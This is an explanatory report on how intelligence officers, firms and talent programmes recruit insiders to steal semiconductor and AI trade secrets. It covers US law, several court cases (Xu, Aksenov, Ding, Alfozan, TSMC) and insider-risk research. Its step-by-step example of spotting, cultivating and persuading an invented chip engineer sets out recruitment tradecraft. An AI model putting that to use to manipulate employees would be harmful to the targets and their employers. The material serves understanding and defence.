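# Recruiting insiders to steal semiconductor and AI trade secrets for states

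## Trade secrets, insiders and how recruitment works

Industrial espionage means taking a company's confidential technology without its consent. States take an interest in it because their firms may get technology sooner than the years it took another country's firms to develop it. Computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI) are among the technologies that governments now most want to have at home. Spies can break into a company's network from outside, or they can approach insiders, who are people with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or knowledge. Insiders include engineers, researchers, contractors and the technicians whom a machine supplier sends to service its equipment. Recruitment means getting an insider to pass on secrets, whether through a job offer from a rival, money for a start-up or tasks set by an intelligence officer.

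### What the law protects

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, whether it is tangible or intangible and however its owner stores it. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, sets three requirements. The information must actually be secret, so that a competitor does not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. It must also have actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

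Defendants often have most to gain from disputing that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, went on trial for copying the company's files on AI infrastructure. His lawyer argued that documents open to thousands of employees could not contain trade secrets, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). "Google chose openness over security," the lawyer told the court. The jury still convicted Ding, and the Ninth Circuit does not require prosecutors to prove that a secret never leaked anywhere. But a company that lets most of its staff read everything makes copying easier and weakens any later claim that the information was secret.

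A trade secret can also be a novel combination of public facts, and this rule matters a good deal in chip-making.

### Recipes, weights and methods

A factory makes a memory chip by putting a silicon wafer through hundreds of steps that lay down thin films, print patterns on them and etch material away. The process recipe lists those steps in order, with the machine settings and materials for each. Samsung's "Process Recipe Plan" for one kind of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, has about 600 steps and gives the equipment and parameters for each, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. The entries include gas flow ratios and settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that carries the pattern. Korean prosecutors say optimising the steps took five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused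 of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*. A specialist might recognise any single step, but a rival lacks the set of values that work together. Those values are hard to find because a change in one step can spoil a later one, and a factory finds good values largely by running wafers and measuring the yield, the share of chips that work.

An AI company's secrets include its model weights, its training methods and the data centre technology it uses to train and run models. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Training methods are the algorithms, data preparation, settings and experimental results that a developer uses to produce its models. The files that Ding took covered data centre technology. They described the architecture of Google's own AI chips, the software through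 which the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

These assets differ in how they can be taken and in what the recipient needs to use them. A large model has billions of weights or more, too many to memorise, so a thief has to move a file, but the recipient then needs very little further help to use it. A training method may fit into a few pages or a conversation, but the recipient needs competent staff to apply it. A process recipe is closer to a training method, because a person can write it down but a factory still has to make it work on its own machines.

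### Three routes to a state

In one route, an intelligence officer finds an insider and sets tasks. The state benefits directly because its own officer chose the target. In MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026), the security services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that Chinese intelligence officers were posing online as recruiters and consultants for fake companies outside China. The bulletin dealt mainly with people who know government and military secrets, so it is better evidence of how officers recruit than of chip theft. *Beijing slams Five Eyes intel alliance over 'espionage'* (Gokce, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called an accusation of spying from an intelligence alliance like Five Eyes "ironic".

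A company can do the recruiting instead, by hiring an insider and expecting them to bring files or know-how. South Korean prosecutors allege that this happened at CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. They say a Samsung researcher who was leaving to join the firm copied out hundreds of process steps by hand, and that the notes were later used to reconstruct the process, according to a wire report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. CXMT began in 2016 with money from local governments and chip-design firms, and soon afterwards hired a former Samsung department head to lead development, according to SamMobile (2025). If the allegation is right, the state may have done no more than invest in CXMT because it wanted a memory industry, perhaps without knowing who the researcher was.

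Some insiders take the material without being approached and then look for a backer. Ding comes close to this pattern. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology, and applied to a Chinese talent programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). But by about June 2022, early in this period, he was already discussing a post as chief technology officer at a Chinese company. Talent programmes are state-funded schemes that offer money, posts or start-up support to experts who bring their skills to the country. *Sentencing Economic Espionage in an Era of Great Power Competition* (Lifhits, 2024) counts hundreds of them in China, at national, local and institutional level, and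 notes that some contracts forbid participants to tell their American employers. These programmes let a state attract stolen material without asking anyone to steal it, though they also attract many people who bring only their own expertise.

How far a private company's gain is also the state's is disputed. Lifhits argues that Chinese firms are "private in name only", and points to a Chinese law that obliges companies to support state intelligence work. In her view, the state can use any competitor built in China from American know-how. But she is arguing for heavier sentences, and the state's ability to use a company is weak evidence that the thief meant to serve the state. Nor is that ability enough to make the company a foreign instrumentality under American law, which defines one as a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates.

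### Where hiring ends and theft begins

Lawful hiring also serves states, often very well. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, the personal skills, talents or abilities that an employee develops at work are not trade secrets. The commentary adds that an employee is free to leave and use those skills, along with any information that is not secret, for someone else. So a government may pay an expert three times her old salary, and she may bring twenty years of judgement about what goes wrong in a factory. Much of that is tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down. She may not bring the recipe, even in her head, because memorised facts can be trade secrets if they meet the ordinary test. If an engineer remembers that a certain approach failed and steers her new employer away from it, lawyers can argue either side.

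The statute also limits how the new employer can obtain a secret. Improper means include bribery and inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works, and independently arriving at the same result are both lawful.

Two federal offences cover the thefts. Section 1831 of the U.S. Code, *Economic espionage*, makes it a crime to knowingly steal, copy, send, receive or buy a trade secret while intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. A person faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. An organisation faces a fine of up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater.

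Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, covers the same acts when someone intends the secret to economically benefit anyone other than its owner, and intends or knows that the owner will be injured. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. No link to a foreign government is required, and the maximum prison term is 10 years.

Both sections cover attempts and conspiracies. Economic espionage does not require the foreign government to gain anything, because the offence depends on what the thief intended or knew, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* also explains. That state of mind is hard to prove. In August 2026 a judge overturned Ding's economic espionage convictions for lack of evidence of his intent or knowledge but left the theft convictions standing, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses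 Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

A live case may not fit any of these categories. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The charge is intercepting oral communications; it does not mention trade secrets. Prosecutors have left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). They also say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to a national AI project, and that he replied he would stay at OpenAI until his stock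 vested, according to the Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal*. Such a job offer is lawful in itself. His lawyers denied that he would flee, citing his application for US citizenship, but the judge refused bail. At that stage he had not said whether he would plead guilty, and OpenAI had found no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

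### The recruitment cycle

Intelligence services treat finding and running a source as a cycle. Burkett describes the CIA's version in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The six steps are spotting, assessing, developing a relationship, recruiting, training and handling, and finally either handing the source over to another officer or ending contact. Suppose the target is Hanne Dahl, an invented engineer who tunes etching steps at a European memory-chip maker.

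**Spotting** starts with something a state doesn't know how to do. Suppose it wants its own memory-chip industry, but its factories cannot get a certain etch to work. An officer looks for people likely to know how among conference speakers, inventors named on patents and users of professional networks. Dahl's profile lists her employer, her job title and the generation of chips she works on.

**Assessing** is mainly about access, which here means whether Dahl can open the whole recipe or only the forty steps that her team owns. The officer also considers her character, including what she lacks or resents and whether she could keep a secret from her colleagues.

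**Cultivating**, which Burkett calls "developing", takes the longest. A consultancy Dahl has never heard of offers to pay her for a short overview of the memory market, based on public sources. The client likes her work and commissions another piece. The Five Eyes bulletin describes much the same sequence. As LatestLY's *Chinese Spies Posing As Recruiters on LinkedIn To Target Government Insiders* summarises it, the applicant answers an advertisement, has a virtual interview and writes a trial report, and then the requests grow more sensitive. Gokce puts the fees at a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, with more offered for more sensitive material. Dahl has so far committed no crime. Her employer's security staff would find little, because she has written everything at home from published material.

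**Asking** may not feel like a turning point to her. Burkett's classic example of a first request is for an internal telephone directory, which is not public but not very secret either. Dahl's client might ask why her company changed its supplier of a gas. If she answers, the officer learns that she will disclose information she shouldn't, and can ask about the settings next.

**Handling** then becomes routine. The officer sets Dahl tasks, questions her about what she brings, pays her and trains her to be careful. Burkett describes a source's life as mostly dull and demanding, and says sources burn out or start making mistakes. Eventually the officer passes Dahl to a successor or drops her.

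A company that recruits by hiring goes through a shorter version of this process, much of it in the open. It spots and assesses candidates through job interviews, which are lawful until someone asks for the old employer's files. The order is reversed with volunteers. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered information for $50,000. The Soviets began cultivating him only after he had sold his first secrets. An employer that watches only for outside approaches will miss volunteers.

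### Why people agree

Officers traditionally sort the motives under the mnemonic MICE: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. In a study Burkett cites of Americans caught spying, 47 per cent of those active in the first 32 years it covered said they did it for money, as did 74 per cent of those exposed in the 1980s. Ideology can last longer than money as a motive. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years, though Cuba paid her no salary. Coercion works badly, and CIA training discourages it, because a blackmailed source resents the officer and does only enough to avoid punishment. Ego covers the wish for recognition or revenge, as with an officer passed over for promotion.

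Most of these cases come from government service, and the motives are based partly on what people said after their arrest. The categories still apply to Dahl, who could be recruited because of a mortgage, loyalty to a country, an affair she wants to hide, or a promotion that went to someone else.

Burkett objects that a single label, such as money, explains very little of what a source goes on to do. Ames went to the Soviet embassy because he wanted $50,000 to avoid bankruptcy, and he planned to sell secrets once. His handler, Victor Cherkashin, told Ames that his safety was the only concern, and that the Soviets could not protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Cherkashin did not threaten him or bargain with him. Ames then wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union, which his need for money does not explain.

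As a replacement Burkett proposes RASCLS, six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion. They describe how people come to say yes:

- **Reciprocation:** people feel bound to repay a favour, even a small one. The client helps Dahl's nephew find an internship.
- **Authority:** people defer to someone who seems to stand for a powerful organisation. The consultancy has a good address and confident staff.
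- **Scarcity:** an offer that is about to lapse looks more valuable. The budget for her next report closes on Friday.
- **Commitment and consistency:** having agreed to something small, people go on acting in line with it. Dahl has already "shared an industry view" twice.
- **Liking:** people trust those who resemble and praise them. Her contact also trained as an engineer and thinks her employer wastes her.
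- **Social proof:** people take their idea of normal conduct from others. Plenty of engineers do this sort of consulting, he says.

MICE describes what makes a person open to an approach, while RASCLS describes what a recruiter does with that opening. RASCLS is therefore also more useful to an employee who wants to notice an approach while it is still harmless. Burkett prefers RASCLS partly because it rests on decades of experiments, but those experiments tested ordinary requests, such as whether people who had refused a large favour would then grant a smaller one. For espionage, he offers famous cases that he reinterprets knowing how they ended, and almost any successful recruitment will show some liking and some reciprocation.

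### How a trusted employee comes to do harm

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in the same CIA journal, gives the employer a larger role than either scheme does. Shaw and Sellers reviewed cases of espionage, leaks, sabotage and workplace violence and found a rough sequence of four elements. A person arrives with predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to an adversary. The person then faces stressors at home, at work or with money, and begins to show concerning behaviour that colleagues can see. The last element is a problematic response from the organisation, which ignores the behaviour or reacts so harshly that it makes matters worse.

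In one possible path, Dahl has already been disciplined once for sharing a password when her father dies and, in the same year, she loses a promotion. She quarrels with her manager and stops coming to meetings. He puts it down to temperament and does nothing, or security staff march her to an interview and humiliate her. Either response makes her more likely to reply when the consultancy writes again. An attentive employer could have diverted her at several points, and Shaw and Sellers stress that even people who show every factor can turn back.

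Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 78 per cent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before they handed over controlled or classified information. Four in five offenders had already come to their organisation's attention. Of 24 convicted American spies in another study, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. These figures include no comparison with employees who stayed honest, and many people who have worked somewhere for ten years have had a bad review or a quarrel. The samples also consist of people who were caught, so they may miss careful spies without such problems. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the science "remains in its infancy" and that its ability to predict who will do harm is not well established.

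They also write that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. That is harder to accept for trade secrets, since the theory grew largely out of work on betrayal and violence. An engineer who takes a recipe to a better-paid job may be sober, well liked and simply ambitious, and may tell himself that he is taking his own work with him. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for current personnel security*, Shaw later added the "crime scripts" that accompany insider acts, which shifts some attention from the person's troubles to how he prepares for the act. For theft of intellectual property, Shaw and Sellers advise investigators to use the critical path only to detect general risk, and then to turn to more specific scales.

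## Approaches by states: trials, charges and intelligence reports

The theories of recruitment described so far are based mostly on people who spied on governments. The evidence that states approach company engineers in the same way is uneven. Convictions deserve the most weight, because the defence has had a chance to question witnesses, dispute documents and appeal. Charges and bail filings give the prosecutors' account before a jury has heard it. Public warnings from intelligence services rarely name a victim or a source, so outsiders cannot check them, though the services may know far more than any court.

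The fullest trial record comes from the American prosecution of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), which runs the country's foreign intelligence operations. The case concerned aircraft engines rather than chips.

### Paid talks for aviation engineers

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu provincial branch, where his job was to obtain foreign military and commercial aviation technology. *United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit decision that upheld his conviction, describes his methods. Between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China. Xu covered their travel and paid them after the talk. His targets included staff of Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine-maker Safran, and he generally chose people with connections to China. He called himself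 Qu Hui and posed as a director of a provincial science association.

An intelligence officer usually can't judge whether a technical answer is valuable, so Xu worked with Chinese specialists from state-owned aviation companies and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. They discussed the wanted technology with him before a visit and met the guest during it. Afterwards they judged how useful the information was and what to ask for next. The lecture gave the visitor an ordinary professional reason to talk about work in front of these specialists.

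In March 2017 Chen Feng wrote on LinkedIn to David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation who specialised in its composite fan blades. Chen said he ran the Nanjing university's international exchange office, and invited Zheng to speak there. Zheng, who was already planning to visit family in China, accepted. He warned Chen that an agreement with GE restricted what he could say about his work. But he did not tell GE about the invitation, and before he left he copied five of its proprietary training documents, all covered by American export rules, to his own computer without permission.

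Chen introduced Zheng to "Qu Hui" in China. After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for his travel and presentation, and Zheng understood that the money came from Xu. Xu told him he was welcome to come back and speak.

By this point Zheng had kept the visit from his employer and copied documents he had no right to take. A colleague who heard about the trip might still have found nothing odd in it, because many universities pay a visiting speaker's fare and a fee. Burkett's principle of commitment suggests why an officer would value such a start even if the talk contained nothing secret.

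### The sting

The FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors later agreed not to charge him. On the FBI's instructions, he told Chen and Xu that he would like to take part in another exchange. He then said he could not come to China because GE was sending him to Europe that spring. Xu agreed to meet him there instead.

Xu now turned from lectures to files, asking for a directory listing every file on Zheng's computer. After receiving it, he telephoned and asked Zheng to download GE files and bring them to the meeting, along with his work computer. He said the files Zheng had provided earlier contained "pretty good stuff". He warned Zheng not to send sensitive material from his GE email address and suggested a coffee shop where other GE employees would not see them.

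Belgian police arrested Xu and an MSS colleague in April 2018, at the FBI's request. Xu was carrying an empty hard drive, blank memory cards, a card reader and envelopes holding $7,000. Agents also found photographs of Zheng and his family, and a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades. They recovered messages about Xu's intelligence work from his and his colleague's phones, but someone remotely wiped a fourth phone soon after the arrest.

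Zheng was working for the FBI during the months when Xu asked him for the most, so the later messages are good evidence of what an officer requests once a source seems willing. They don't show how often engineers agree, or what Zheng would have done if the FBI had never contacted him.

### What the jury decided

When Belgium sent Xu to the United States, he became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited there for trial, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him on all four counts: conspiracy and attempt to commit economic espionage, and conspiracy and attempt to steal trade secrets.

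Xu argued at trial that he had wanted only open-source information. The appeal judges found the evidence against this claim "voluminous". He had used a false name with Zheng, prepared a different cover story for Europe and taken care to keep GE from noticing, none of which he needed to do to get published material. The cash and the empty storage devices were also evidence against his claim.

Prosecutors also called James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, who explained the recruitment cycle to the jury and compared Xu's messages with it. Olson said that when Xu asked for the laptop, the operation was moving into its "producing stage". The defence objected that Olson was telling the jury what Xu had been thinking, which American rules of evidence forbid an expert to do. The trial judge instructed jurors to ignore any opinion about Xu's intent, and the Sixth Circuit held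 that Olson had only compared Xu's conduct with normal espionage practice. The comparison was probably the weaker part of the prosecution's evidence, because the early steps of the cycle fit many innocent contacts. Honest conference organisers also find specialists, flatter them, pay them and invite them back, though they would not ask, as Xu did, for a list of every file on a speaker's work computer.

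The defence's other main objection was that prosecutors had bundled several unrelated schemes into each conspiracy charge, so some jurors might have convicted Xu over GE and others over a hacking operation against Safran. The judges replied that the crime in a conspiracy is the agreement. The jurors had to agree unanimously that one existed, that Xu joined it, and that someone in it took a step to carry it out, but not on which step. The verdict therefore firmly supports the account of a five-year plan to take aviation secrets, and the separate counts of attempt do the same for the account of the approach to GE. The jury made no separate findings on the other companies.

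A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in November 2022. The length depended partly on how much he had intended GE to lose, which is hard to estimate for a theft that failed. Probation officers started from GE's figure of $107 million for developing one engine and put the intended loss at roughly $65 million to $150 million. Xu's lawyers argued that the intended loss should be zero because any harm to GE's competitive position was speculative. The judge assumed that a rival Chinese engine would take no more than 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business, and counted only one year. That gave $50,094,000, which implies annual profits of about $5 billion. The lower figure reduced the recommended range from 262–327 months to 210–262, and the judge chose 240 months. Both methods estimate the loss Xu intended for GE, not what China gained.

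Xu's appeal failed in July 2024. The court rejected his arguments again in an amended opinion that August, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024). Fox Business' *Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for espionage targeting GE Aviation* reports that Chinese officials had called the charges a "pure fabrication".

### Chip files for a contact in Russia

A Dutch court has convicted a chip engineer of passing files abroad, but it is less certain whether an intelligence service recruited him. German Aksenov, a Russian citizen, worked in the Dutch semiconductor industry from 2015 to 2024, including at NXP, which makes chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print patterns on them. In July 2025 the Rotterdam court sentenced him to three years in prison for computer intrusion and for illegally giving technical assistance to Russia, according to Reuters'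 *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025).

Aksenov copied files from both companies' systems for a contact in Russia, and had opened some of them specifically for that purpose. For several years he also opened files outside the scope of his job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*, which draws on the court's notice. The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over tech espionage* reports that the indictment described the material as information on how to configure chip production lines. Such information is close to a process recipe, and a country under sanctions cannot easily buy it. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that the court heard at trial that he sorted the documents into folders on a hard drive, shared them through an online storage service and probably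 also delivered some in person on visits to Moscow. Aksenov denied the charges.

Accounts of who received the files differ. The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025) describes the recipient as Russian intelligence and reports that prosecutors said Aksenov was expected to give the files to an agent of the FSB, Russia's security service. Computable reports that the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had told investigators that Aksenov had been in contact with an employee of a Russian intelligence service. Reuters mentions only a contact in Russia, and the Associated Press (2025) only a person there. The safest reading is that the court found a transfer to someone in Russia, while the claim about an intelligence officer comes from the prosecution and the AIVD.

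The court did not need to settle the point. Aksenov's offence was giving technical assistance to a person in Russia or for use there, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands*, a law firm's note on the judgment. A prosecutor who relies on sanctions therefore has to prove where the help went, while an American charge of economic espionage requires proof of the thief's state of mind. Dutch prosecutors could also have used export controls, and a lawyer quoted in WorldECR (2025) thought they had avoided doing so "probably for technical reasons of Dutch criminal law". Sending the same files to a contact in a country not under sanctions would have required a different charge.

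Aksenov's motive is also unclear. Prosecutors asked for four years in prison, but the court acquitted him of taking payment and sentenced him to three. He may have acted out of loyalty, as a favour to someone he knew, or for money that nobody could trace. Xu's case is unusual because investigators seized the recruiter's phones as well as questioning the insider. The Rotterdam court had only Aksenov before it, and his contact was in Russia.

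### Talent programmes as an open channel

China can also get foreign expertise without using false names. Its best-known talent programme was the Thousand Talents Plan, whose successor is Qiming. Joining such a scheme can be lawful. A chip designer might move to Shanghai for a laboratory and a large salary, just as they might move to Texas for the same reasons.

The difficulty arises when people keep their old job and sign contracts that require them to hide the new one. An employer that does not know about a second job cannot check for a conflict of interest or restrict the person's access to files. Hiding the job may also breach an employment contract. It does not show that the employee took a trade secret, since people hide second jobs for many reasons, including to keep two salaries.

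To prove theft, an investigator still has to identify a particular secret, show that the person copied it or passed it on without permission, and show the person's intent. An application can help with intent because candidates often explain what they will do for the country. Linwei Ding wrote in his that his company's product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at an international level, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

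Most people who describe their patriotism in an application have stolen nothing. Membership is a poor basis for accusing someone, though it gives an employer reason to ask what else they have agreed to do.

### Warnings about recruiters online

The Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026 described intelligence officers who pose as recruiters and consultants, and Xu's trial supports part of that account. Chen found Zheng on LinkedIn, offered him money for something harmless, and left the sensitive requests for later. But the bulletin warned mainly of fake companies outside China, whereas Zheng was invited to a real university and gave a talk there, so checking only whether the host existed would not have exposed the approach.

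The security services behind the bulletin see many more approaches than reach a court, including those that fail because the target reports them. But they have reasons to keep the details secret, and a general warning doesn't show how many approaches officers made, how many succeeded or how many concerned chips. No court has examined the bulletin, and China's denials don't help much in judging it, because its officials rejected the charges against Xu just as firmly before a jury convicted him.

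### The recordings at OpenAI

The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer, in October 2026. The indictment of 27 October kept the original charge of intercepting oral communications and did not add theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

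Prosecutors allege that around 28 September a former OpenAI engineer plugged a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with governments, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors also say he encrypted the memory card and had photographs of at least one other hidden recorder on his phone. OpenAI found the device about two days after he allegedly installed it, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

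Investigators then searched his computer and found more than 160 hours of audio, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of the Financial Times' reporting. In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said that dozens of the recordings came from meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and that many involved "what may be trade secrets". They said he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content, transcribed some with AI and uploaded at least some to an online storage service, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His phone also held a photograph of a confidential document that appeared to set out terms for a partnership with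 another company.

Prosecutors claim that he recorded meetings throughout September and that the device was behind a television for two days at the end of the month. If both claims are right, he must have made most of the recordings earlier or with other equipment, and OpenAI did not notice at the time.

### Contacts with Saudi officials

Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with the member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join a national AI project. The court filing does not say whether the royal told him to record anything or take information, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026), which cites CNBC.

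Prosecutors say that in August and September he was also in contact with people at the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. They allege that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI software tool, about the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. One set of queries was about a visit by ministry officials to OpenAI on 9 September. Antena 3 reports that Alswaha came to San Francisco that month and attended a round table that Alfozan hosted.

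Such information could be valuable to a state even if it contained no technology. A ministry negotiating with OpenAI would benefit from knowing what the company's executives thought of the deal, or what terms they had offered someone else. But Alfozan, as OpenAI's only Saudi employee, had an obvious reason to be curious about the company's Saudi business. He was also well known among people who worked between Silicon Valley and Saudi Arabia, and his contact with the minister was partly public.

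His lawyers say that he has "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and that he gave investigators access to his phone. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. Curiosity would explain an interest in building recorders more easily than dozens of catalogued meetings, if prosecutors have described the files accurately. But the files aren't evidence that he sent them to anyone in Saudi Arabia. He could have wanted them for his own business, or to make himself more useful in his next job, without anyone asking him to collect them.

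In Xu's case, investigators had direct evidence of tasking: an officer's messages asking for particular files, his list of technical questions and the cash he brought to the meeting. In 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent without notifying the American government, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employee convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022). Prosecutors said an adviser to the crown prince had given him at least $300,000 and a luxury watch, and that he had passed on private information about users. That case concerned dissidents' personal data rather than technology. It makes Saudi recruitment inside an American technology company more plausible, but it is not evidence about what Alfozan did.

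### What prosecutors have told the court

In the week before a bail hearing on 24 November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign government's agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and "trade-secret material on his computer".

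Both statements can be true, because an engineer can have a company's secrets on his own computer without having committed theft of trade secrets. That crime also depends on what he meant to do with them. The eavesdropping charge is simpler because prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone was meant to benefit or that the conversations contained a trade secret. Prosecutors say the investigation is continuing, so they may add charges.

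Senior officials have made statements about the case that do not appear in the charge. According to the Hindustan Times, Kash Patel, the FBI's director, said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case had implications for national security. The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, told the lawyers at the November hearing, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

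Tse had refused bail in October, when the Saudi consulate's offer to pay the full amount troubled him. He now released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Alfozan was to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). Alfozan's lawyer answered that his client had complied with every condition and would not flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The court scheduled a 3 December hearing on the request.

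Much of what the public knows about Alfozan's Saudi contacts comes from this dispute over bail. Prosecutors say he had booked a one-way flight to Riyadh, due to leave three days after the date of his arrest, and that a Saudi military official bought tickets for his wife and baby son, who left without him. He was also about to begin two months of parental leave, so the trip may have been for family reasons. The prosecutors' claims bear mainly on whether he would stay for his trial, while a jury would have to decide whether he secretly recorded other people's conversations. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

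## Chip engineers as the route: court cases and raids in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026). South Korea is home to Samsung and SK hynix, two of the three largest makers of DRAM. Chip engineers in both countries have gone on trial over stolen secrets. Former colleagues or new employers sought those secrets more often than intelligence officers like Xu did.

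### Photographs of the 2-nanometre process

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer, someone who works out why some chips on a wafer fail. He worked for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for firms such as Nvidia and Apple. He then moved to the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, whose parent is Japan's largest maker of chip-making equipment, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026).

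Tokyo Electron already supplied TSMC with etching machines for other processes. To supply them for the 2-nanometre process too, it needed its machine to pass TSMC's tests. ("2-nanometre" names a generation of chips, not the size of any part of them.) In August 2023 Chen asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to help him improve the machine's results, according to 王, in *台積電內鬼洩密案 陳力銘等3人上訴、其餘被告不上訴確定*, a report in Taiwan's Liberty Times.

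Wu and Ko, who still worked at TSMC, opened confidential files on their company laptops, and Chen photographed the screens with his phone. The files covered process details and experimental results. The men met in a TSMC meeting room, in a Japanese-style bar and at Wu's and Ko's homes, according to the United Daily News report *台積電洩密案定讞！前工程師陳力銘判關10年 陳韋傑不認罪判關6年*.

The machine failed its test in late 2024. Chen Li-ming kept asking for files until May 2025 because he hoped to reverse the decision or win orders for other etching steps. He also had a third source at TSMC, Chen Wei-chieh, who sent him photographs of files on the 14-angstrom process, a later generation. Chen Wei-chieh was not authorized to open that database and used a colleague's account without the colleague's knowledge, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Chen Li-ming wanted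 those files for market research, to estimate how much of the equipment for the new process Tokyo Electron could hope to supply.

Chen Li-ming's sources had worked alongside him, so he didn't need the false name and university lecture that Xu used to get near an engineer. He could skip most of the recruitment cycle because he already knew who had access and who was likely to agree, and he didn't have to build trust over months. According to the United Daily News, he pleaded with the others by appealing to old friendship, and he acted as he did because he wanted to do well in his new job. Reports of the judgment mention no bribe.

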